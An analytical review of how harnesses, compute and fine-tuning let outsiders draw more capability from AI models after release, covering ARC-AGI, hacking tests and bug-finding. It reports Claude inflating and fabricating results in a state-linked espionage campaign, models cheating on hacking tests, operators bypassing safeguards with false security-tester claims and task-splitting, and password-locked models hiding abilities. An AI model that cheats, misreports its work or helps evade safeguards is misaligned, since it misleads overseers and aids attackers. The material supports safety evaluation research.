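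Some models are too weak to benefit from a more elaborate harness. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 100 puzzles in the style of the first ARC-AGI collection. The model solved 31 in a plain loop but only 18 in a harness with more features, because it struggled to operate the harness. Further training largely fixed this, so an outsider who has the model's weights may be able to do the same.

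*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made up of small games, using manuals written by GPT-5.6. That is an impressive score for a cheap model, but a manual for a public game gives the model knowledge of that game more than a better way of reasoning.

### Letting a model design the harness

Greenblatt spent six days on his prompts. Lee and colleagues gave most of that kind of work to a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent could open a folder containing every harness tried so far, with its scores and full logs of what the model did. It looked for the causes of failures and wrote a new harness, which their software tested before adding the results to the folder. A typical run tried about 60 harnesses and finished within hours.

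In a text-classification task, the typical harness from the search scored 50.0% when the agent could read the logs, and 34.6% when it could see only the earlier code and scores.

Lee and colleagues also searched for a harness for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing computer commands. Opus 4.6 completed 58.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, its developer's harness, and 76.4% in the best harness they found. Another outside harness, ForgeCode, was listed at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from the published code.

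The 58.0% is weaker evidence than it seems that a developer's product again left a lot of ability unused. Outside teams had been tuning harnesses to these 89 public tasks, and Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same ones. They checked the code for leaked answers, which would catch outright cheating but not a harness that merely suited those tasks.

In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same search method on one set of coding tasks and tested the resulting harness on another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 73.2% with the original harness to 69.0% with the new one. The new harness fixed failures worth 12.7 points but introduced new ones worth 16.8.

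Their own method adds short reminders that appear only in certain situations, such as when the model is about to declare a task finished. They discarded any reminder that appeared almost all the time or depended on the solution to one task. The rest raised scores by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all 12 combinations of model, harness and test that they tried. Some of these gains are tiny, since a single task on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is worth 1.1 points.

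DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the reminders, up from 89.9% without them in its developer's own harness. GPT-6 Astra, by reputation a much stronger model, also has a published score of 89.9%, but it ran in a plain harness, so we can't tell from these results how it would have scored with the same help.

An automated search can even produce a harness that raises a score without using the model. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examines a harness that the Meta-Harness method produced for a very small model on ALFWorld, a test of household chores described in text. The code listed the likely locations of 47 objects and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning things, and it chose every action without calling the model. Such a result is not evidence of what the model can do, so anyone assessing an outsider's claim should check how much the model contributed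 to the gain.

Models also differ greatly in how well they design harnesses. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had leading models build their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice, over 27 separate runs. The results ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and they improved more on games the models had practised on than on new games.

### GPT-6 Astra and a harness that was too plain

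In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed, and 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human standard.

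ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026 and kept outside harnesses off its official leaderboard because a builder could write knowledge of the games into them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports, for example, that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% in an outside harness. On another game, it scored 0% both ways.

The official harness was deliberately minimal, and scores stayed low. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, scored 7.78% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed part of the low score to memory. One of the two settings retains the model's reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, condenses a long history so the model can keep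 using it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the only things Astra carried from one move to the next were the notes it chose to write down. The second, called the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations.

The best scores in the two harnesses came from different reasoning-effort settings, but Astra also scored much higher with the adapter when the settings were the same. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, the whole test cost $17,332 instead of $26,098.

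Greenblatt and Poetiq had added something that the developer's product lacked, whereas the outside testers of Astra had left out features that OpenAI already provided. The 37-point difference is an elicitation gap but not a post-release gain, because OpenAI had recommended these features five weeks earlier.

ARC Prize reasonably used a plain harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it now publishes both scores. The higher score matters more for a safety test, because real users will have the developer's features switched on. An independent tester who runs every model in one simple harness could badly underestimate some of them.

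In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test that program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. This refinement loop, which uses the game itself as the checker, probably helps a good deal. But the 13.33% came from the official harness, which doesn't preserve the model's memory, so some of the 82-point gain may come from restoring it. They also replayed any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. ARC Prize hasn't verified the score.

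### Where the gains run out

A refinement loop, like the extra computing in AISI's tests, helps where there is something to check answers against. ARC-AGI puzzles come with examples, and software either passes its tests or fails them. ARC Prize expects accuracy to keep rising with the logarithm of the computing used, as long as an outside checker can recognise a right answer. No such checker exists for a business strategy or a theory of history, and a loop that relied on the model to judge its own work could keep refining a wrong answer. Hacking tasks often provide a clear signal of success, which is one reason to expect similar gains there.

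Gains also shrink as a model approaches a perfect score. Imbue's harness added 27 points to Gemini 3 Flash but only 7 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had less than 12 points left to gain. Xia and colleagues give a formula for this. If a model solves a share p of the tasks, and a harness repairs a share r of its failures but spoils a share q of its successes, the score changes by (1 − p)r − pq. A harness that repairs 40% of failures helps a model that solves half the tasks as long as it spoils fewer than 40% of the model's successes. For a model that solves 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 4% of its successes.

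A small gain in an already high score can still matter. Imbue's harness removed a quarter of Kimi K2.5's failures and 59% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so by that measure it helped the strongest model most. A job of ten independent steps would succeed about 28% of the time if each step had an 88.1% chance of success, and about 60% of the time if each had a 95.1% chance.

Most of these harnesses do only one kind of task. When an observer said Poetiq's solver might be useless outside ARC-AGI, the company agreed that the solver was specialised but said the system behind it was general. Greenblatt had warned in 2024 that heavy elicitation could raise ARC-AGI scores enormously without helping on more realistic work. The evidence for wider use is better within programming. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) moved automatically designed harnesses from one programming language to another and found a benefit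 in 18 of 20 cases, though how much of the benefit remained depended heavily on the new language.

Finally, developers' newer models can outperform older models run with outside harnesses. ARC Prize predicted in December 2025 that general versions of these methods would move "behind the API", into the commercial models. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was scoring 88.1% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with no outside harness, far above what Poetiq had got from its predecessor. Better built-in reasoning probably explains some of that improvement, and familiarity with the test may also contribute. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention them.

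Outsiders can then start again from the better model, often at lower cost. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open-weight Qwen model that ran without internet access on four modest graphics processors and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder combined a harness with further training, so the harness alone doesn't account for the score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the fully private puzzles in the official results of the same contest. The best entry a year earlier had scored 24%. All the winning systems are open source, and anyone can run them offline.

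## Cyberattack and bug-finding systems built around released models

Since 2025, both real attacks and tests have provided evidence that harnesses built by outsiders help models with hacking, as they do with puzzles.

### The spying campaign that used Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built an automated system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

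The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs and assigned them to separate copies of Claude. It tracked their findings, determined when to start the next stage, and could resume a campaign days later. People chose the targets and decided when to go from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

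Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests. Activity peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. This is good evidence that the attack was largely automated, but an estimate based on activity gives little weight to the few minutes people spent deciding whom to attack and whether to go ahead.

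Claude also slowed the group down by often exaggerating its results and sometimes making them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It could do this only because the requests ran through its own service. No developer would have seen the activity if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

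Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which didn't name the victims or publish technical evidence that others could check, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, criticised this omission soon after the report came out. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. In the report, Anthropic also recommended AI for cyber defence, which it sells. The account may still be true, but the 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate.

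### How much the harness contributed

Goemans and colleagues cite the campaign as a case in which a harness made a model more dangerous. Anthropic's description partly supports this. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and put their own effort into connecting them to Claude. Their harness let Claude act on other people's computers, retain information for days, and work on many targets at once. But Claude supplied the skill to make sense of unfamiliar systems and write code to attack them.

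Without a comparison, nobody can say how much the model and the harness each contributed. Separating their effects would require one run with Claude Code alone and another with the same harness around a weaker model.

The operators also bypassed Claude's safeguards by telling it that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences. The harness split the attack into small jobs, which both made Claude more effective and helped to bypass the safeguards, since each job looked harmless by itself.

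Whether the campaign also revealed a post-release gain depends on what Anthropic already knew. The company said it had expected such abilities to keep developing but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale, which suggests that at least the scale surprised it.

### Bug-finding systems

Security researchers use similar systems to find flaws so they can be fixed. The most valuable finds are zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. According to Goemans and colleagues, Google's Big Sleep became the first AI agent to discover one in 2024. It gave a language model a code browser and a debugger.

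Google built both Big Sleep and the model inside it. A developer that makes this kind of improvement itself can take the result into account in its next safety test, but it lacks that advantage when an outsider does the same thing, as many have. For example, *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a research prototype called IronCurtain. One of its agents reads a running log of the investigation and decides which specialised agent should work next. IronCurtain's designer reports finding new zero-days with two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model.

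The company AISLE reported in August that it had found six new flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had found none. AISLE uses models from several developers, so the result shows the value of a good system but not how much that system improved any one model's performance.

### Could small models have found the same flaws as Mythos?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations so they could fix important software first. If outsiders could find similar bugs with a cheap model and a good harness, restricting Mythos would achieve much less, and several companies would already have released models that were better at finding bugs than most people realised.

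Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder, argued that this was largely the case. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, on two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, where code copied data from the network without checking that it would fit in the space provided. The other, in the related system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much subtler, because it arose only when certain numbers were so far apart that the code compared them wrongly.

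For each flaw, Fort gave the models the one function that contained it, along with some explanation of what the code did, rather than asking them to search for it. For the OpenBSD flaw, Fort also prompted them to consider how the code compared numbers that had wrapped around, which was central to the flaw. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw.

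A reader then pointed out that one of the successful models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort ran six of the models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in every run on the original code, but three also reported a flaw in every run on the repaired code, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The perfect detection score was therefore much less impressive than it looked, because a model that reports a flaw in both versions doesn't help distinguish them.

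The main objection was that Fort had given the models the easier half of the job. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test in which another security company gave five models the whole file and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw, and none gave a fully correct answer. GPT-5.4 came closest for FreeBSD, identifying the right function and explaining part of the problem in two attempts.

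Semgrep concluded that the models needed "extremely revealing hints", but its own results support Fort more than that conclusion suggests. When Semgrep gave the models only the relevant function, the three leading commercial ones recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts, so narrowing the search was enough for that flaw. The OpenBSD flaw remained hard, and only 4 of 40 attempts named all three parts of the problem. One of those four still concluded that the code was safe.

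### A harness that does the searching

Fort had argued from the start that a good harness would narrow the search by itself. Fort, in *System Over Model*, tested this with nano-analyzer, a simple program that examines every file separately:

1. A cheap model writes a short briefing on the file, including where it receives data from outside.
2. The model uses the briefing to look for common kinds of flaw.
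3. The model reviews each suspected flaw several times and can search the rest of the code for evidence. A final review decides whether to report it.

Six models each examined the complete FreeBSD file three times through this harness. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 attempts and correctly did not flag the repaired version in 17 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired function every time in the earlier test, but never did so with the harness. However, it found the real flaw in two of three attempts, down from three of three. The two tests used different prompts and very few runs, but they suggest that the harness reduced the model's false alarms while causing it to miss some real flaws.

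| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The flawed function, with context and hints | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep, function only | The flawed function | Three leading models recognised it in all 24 attempts | 4 of 40 attempts named every part |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file and a plain request | No fully correct answer in 40 attempts | No fully correct answer in 40 attempts |
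| Fort, second test | The file, through nano-analyzer | 13 of 18 attempts found it | No result given |

Fort wrote nano-analyzer after Anthropic had published the flaw, so its prompts may have suited that case unusually well. The new flaws it found are better evidence. Fort used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, to scan about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD in ten hours. All the scans and tests cost less than $100 in total. The scan produced hundreds of reports, and Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared to commit a fix. The assistants may have been much stronger than the scanning model, so the results can't be credited to the small model alone.

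An outsider's test of the same program shows how much that last stage of checking matters. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran the program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Both missed the famous flaw at first. On repeated runs, Gemma 4 31B found it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b accepted it as real in 11 of 14 reviews. The whole experiment cost about $12. A single failed attempt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, particularly when trying again costs so little.

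False alarms were the bigger problem. Only one of the 30 reports from Gemma's first run described a real defect. clearbluejar, who had never worked on nano-analyzer, added a stage to it in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspected flaw. This reduced the 30 reports to 5. The famous flaw had not been among the 30, so clearbluejar tested it separately, and it passed the new stage five times out of five.

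### What the larger models added

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester, concludes that Mythos is probably much better than other models at finding and exploiting flaws. The review notes that Fort did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw in the second test. It also cites ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a browser component into a working attack. Mythos took full control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Fort never tested whether small models could build working attacks and accepted that this might require a model like Mythos.

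Results from real software are mixed. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026 and attributed 271 of them to Mythos, according to the review. But Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, and AISLE later found six more that Mythos had missed. Companies on both sides of the dispute sell AI for security work. Nobody has run Mythos and a small model through the same harness on the same unexamined code.

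The evidence so far fits a pattern described in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk. The paper estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to perform as well. Smaller models benefit more from extra inference compute on easy tasks, and larger models benefit more on long, difficult ones. Scanning every file with a cheap model is a reasonable substitute for using a more intelligent one if the flaw is easy to recognise once the model looks at it, but a poor one if almost every attempt would miss it.

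### Token budgets on simulated networks

AISI's tests show how much a model's success at hacking can depend on its token budget. In The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it, and anyone willing to pay for a longer run could have found otherwise.

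AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI expected further progress from larger token budgets and future models. The simulation was easier than many real networks because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

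The same pattern appears in AISI's narrower hacking exercises, where models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of the same size takes more tokens. Still, a larger budget can lower the average cost of a success, which AISI recommends calculating by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed, a measure proposed by its testing partner Irregular. For example, if a $10 run succeeds 5% of the time and a $50 run succeeds half the time, a success costs $200 on average with the small budget and $100 with the large one.

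Newer models make better use of a large token budget. Older models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens helped little. This makes it harder to set a safety buffer, because outsiders may get a much larger gain from the next model than they got from the last.

A better model can also succeed where its predecessor fails. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a much better protected network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. For GPT-6.2 Astra, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the count as 12 successes out of 12. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures their ability and not what an ordinary user could get them to do.

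Some high scores may also be misleading because the model cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Testers need to read what the model did before treating a surprising success as a capability gain.

### Biology, chemistry and answers that software can't check

A hacking agent can find out within seconds whether an idea works. Someone using a model to plan a chemical synthesis or grow a microbe may need days of laboratory work to learn the same thing, as well as materials and practical skill. A harness can't try thousands of variations under those conditions, so the gains from hacking tests don't simply carry over to biological or chemical threats.

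*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports an experiment in which models could repeatedly submit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. When the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, the share of questions that a model eventually solved rose by 25.2 percentage points over its first attempt. Without this feedback, it rose by 9.3 points. Feedback made no significant difference on a set of difficult mathematics problems or on command-line tasks, where the models had tools and could test their own work.

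Even the 9.3 points may be more than a real user would get, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the answers was correct. A user without the answer key would have to pick out the correct one. On HealthBench, the set of medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, though, a second model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some tests. A model's judgement can therefore partly replace an automatic check, at least on questions it understands well enough to mark.

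Some dangerous work in biology is also done on a computer. Developers restrict access to some biological AI tools for safety, so AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published tools from limited information, and published the results in October 2026. An agent can run and debug this software like any other program, so outsiders' harnesses may well help with it.

Laboratory work has no quick check, which makes it harder for outsiders to discover a better method but also harder for a developer to rule one out. A company can rerun a hacking test overnight with a new harness, but to learn whether the same harness helps a novice in a laboratory, it would have to recruit people and watch them try.

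## Why tests before release can miss gains found afterwards

Light testing explains some of the gains that outsiders have found. But even a careful developer should expect to miss something. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model.
2. Release adds people, time and specialist knowledge to the search for better methods.
3. Once somebody finds a method, others can copy it and often use it on other models.
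4. Nothing automatically reopens the decision to release the model.

If all four premises are true, a developer can read its test results correctly and still approve a release that turns out months later to have been a mistake, even though the weights haven't changed. Some of these premises have much better evidence than others.

### What a test score leaves out

A model that completes a task can do that task, but a failure shows only that the testers' method didn't work. No number of failures proves that every other method would fail too. So it is almost a matter of logic that a test shows only what the testers managed to elicit. It is harder to say how much a typical test misses.

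Tests before release can miss gains partly because their computing budgets are small. On hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the compute a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, a one-hour task uses millions, and a week-long task uses billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A small budget can also make models appear to improve more slowly than they do. AISI tracked the length of hacking tasks that the strongest models could handle over a year of releases. The trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

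AISI treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the tokens run out. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance never levelled off. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes its results as a conservative lower bound, because the tests used one simple harness and none of the more elaborate ways to spend tokens.

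The choice of harness can matter as much as the budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. The simplest harness had different tools from the others, and Starace kept every model's reasoning mode off, so the 28-point difference may not carry over to ordinary use.

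More elaborate harnesses are not always better, though. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared how long a task two models could complete in METR's plain harness and in their developers' own coding products, which people sometimes argue must get more out of the models. When METR resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the plain harness in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. A simple harness can evidently match both products, at least on tests with no human to consult, although someone may still build a harness that does better than all of these.

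### People, time and better tools

Testers have limited time. According to Starace, METR's main study of how long a task models can complete spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the harness for two of the models and less for the rest. After a release, anyone interested can keep looking for gains for as long as the model remains available.

But few users are looking for new abilities, and researchers often test configurations that are behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* audited 4,766 papers and found that the median one had tested a configuration 10.85 points below the best of its time on an index of general ability. Far fewer people are therefore doing informed searches after release than the number of users suggests. Still, the best outsider matters more than the typical one, because a single success is enough to show that the developer's score was too low.

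Outsiders also get better tools over time, including newer models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, write harnesses to help the weaker GPT-5.4 mini answer questions about what characters in short stories believe and want. Each builder model saw 195 sample questions with answers and revised its harness until it judged the harness good enough. The best harness raised GPT-5.4 mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%.

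Much of this gain came from moving the reasoning out of GPT-5.4 mini and into ordinary code, and fixed rules were enough to solve one of the four sets of questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence of hidden ability in GPT-5.4 mini than it appears from the numbers. Still, users get the better answers either way, and the people who tested GPT-5.4 mini before its release couldn't have used GPT-5.5 to help.

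### If one attempt in 2,000 succeeds

Suppose a dangerous method exists and each informed attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^n. That is about 5% for a testing team that makes 100 attempts, and about 99% for 10,000 attempts after release.

Under the same assumptions, a short, failed search is only weak evidence that no such method exists. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one does. If it exists, 100 attempts will all fail 95% of the time, so their failure should lower the developer's estimate only to about 49%. After 10,000 failures, the estimate should be below 1%.

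Real attempts are not independent, because people read the same blog posts and try the same tricks. If 10,000 attempts contained only 500 different ideas, as they might, the chance of success would be 22%. But people also learn from each other. Jeremy Berman began with Ryan Greenblatt's published method for ARC-AGI puzzles, which gave him much better odds than starting from nothing.

The odds also vary from one searcher to another. If a laboratory's staff know the model so well that each of their attempts has a 1 in 200 chance, they have a 39% chance of finding the method in their 100 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the model has the ability. If it doesn't, outsiders won't find a method that works, however many attempts they make.

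### How well methods carry over

Anyone can copy a published harness, but it may not suit another model. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex did transfer. It was run unchanged on six other models, and all six improved on Terminal-Bench, by an average of about 10 percentage points. One open-weight model, GLM-5, went from 50.0% to 73.3%. However, the held-out set had only 18 tasks, so a single task was worth more than 5 points.

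*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It compared harnesses for research problems across 12 pairings of a model and a problem. No harness was best in all 12, and complicated designs often did worse than simpler ones.

Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*, suggest why both results can be true. A specialised harness typically makes up for the weaknesses of the model it was designed for, and another model will have different weaknesses. They therefore automated the building process, in this case for agents that repair security flaws:

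1. The model attempts a batch of repairs in its current harness, and software checks each one.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the full record, compares failed attempts with successful ones on the same flaw, and proposes changes to the instructions, tools or helper agents.
3. The software tries the changed harness on separate tasks and keeps it only if the success rate rises and a fresh set of runs confirms the improvement.

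After at most 12 rounds, three open-weight models' success rates rose by 10.6 to 36.1 percentage points on three sets of flaws that the process had not used. The median improvement was 77% of the starting score. A harness built for one model didn't necessarily help another, and each model did best with its own harness.

Copying a finished harness therefore works less reliably than copying a procedure that builds one. Lbath and colleagues published their code, so others can run their procedure on each new model. They intended it for defence, but a similar procedure would presumably work for any task that software can score, including some kinds of attack.

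### Whether anyone reopens the decision

Goemans and colleagues write that most safety work on models is done before release, and that norms for the period afterwards are only now emerging. A developer can promise to test again, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it planned tests every three months. This works only if the developer hears about new methods outsiders find for increasing the model's capabilities, and can still change or restrict the model. It may never hear about a method that the finder keeps secret, and if it has published the weights, its later decisions don't affect the copies people already have.

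### The same gain inside and outside a laboratory

A laboratory's own staff also find better ways to use its models, but those gains are easier to manage.

| | Found inside the laboratory | Found outside after release |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The weights, and versions without safeguards | Usually a product or API with safeguards on, but full access to open-weight models |
| Compute | A great deal, though other projects compete for it | Little for most people, a lot for some companies and governments |
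| Searchers | Staff and invited testers | Possibly thousands, few of them well informed |
| Specialist knowledge | Staff and hired experts | Any field, including secret knowledge |
| Who learns of it first | The developer | The finder, who may tell nobody |
| Safety staff see it before use | Usually, if the company's procedures work | Only if the finder reports it and waits |
| Speed of spread | The developer decides, unless there is a leak | Very fast once somebody publishes usable code |
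| Can the developer undo it? | Yes, by delaying release or adding safeguards | Partly for hosted models, not for open weights |

The laboratory's greatest technical advantage is its access to the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods meant to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a small Llama model, then tried to restore it. One of the best methods cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best attack that changed only the prompt raised the score to 28%, while the best attack that changed the weights or the model's internal activity raised it to 66%.

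A tester who could only write prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The researchers had suppressed the knowledge themselves, so this wasn't a post-release gain. But fine-tuning attacks in the experiment generally recovered more than even the best prompts, so a developer can use them to make a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve.

Developers don't always use this advantage. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't include attacks on the weights, although anyone would be able to download them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what companies disclose, lists at least one company that had tested a version without safeguards but didn't mention training it for the dangerous task. It found no reported tests for some companies.

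Laboratories also know things about a model that outside testers have to take on trust. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements about the model's training, its expected capabilities and how to get the best performance from it.

### Testers as stand-ins for attackers

To judge whether a release is safe, a developer has to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people who would use it to cause harm, but it doesn't have to outdo every outsider. Joshua Clymer develops this idea in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. The developer's testers play the part of malicious users and try to get the model to do something dangerous. If the testers have more skill and more working hours than those users, their best result is an upper limit on what those users could achieve. Clymer's example is a team of 100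 full-time contractors, which would probably be larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try.

Companies and universities publish new harnesses and training methods all the time, and a lone terrorist needs only enough skill to use one. Testers would therefore have to anticipate the work of everybody who publishes. Clymer accepts that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

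Clymer proposes dividing the future into periods. For each period, the developer makes a cautious assumption about which methods are available and treats them as fixed. It tests the model again when better methods appear. The contractors who do the testing can read the same papers as terrorists, so they are still more capable than the terrorists at each test. The developer can also try to forecast improvements in methods. This approach works only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

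This seems a good answer to attackers who rely on published work, if the tests are close together. Someone could still use a new method in the days or weeks before the next test. It is a weaker answer to a government's hacking group, which can build its own harness and keep it secret. A hundred contractors may be less capable than such a group, and they can't read its methods.

Goemans and colleagues see developers moving towards a similar standard. Developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, because the model's absolute limit is so hard to find. Testers can answer this question, but their answer holds only for the resources and time they chose.

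### Models with abilities hidden on purpose

Normally, nobody can check how much a test has missed, because nobody knows the model's full ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password and compared the results with what the models could do with it.

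Ordinary prompting failed to recover the hidden ability unless the prompt contained something very close to the password, but fine-tuning worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

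Fine-tuning on poorer examples, produced by the weaker model Llama 7B, recovered only part of the ability, however many examples the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. This often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a good answer, because there was then almost nothing to reward. In mathematics, for example, it did badly when the locked model was imitating a model that could solve hardly any of the problems.

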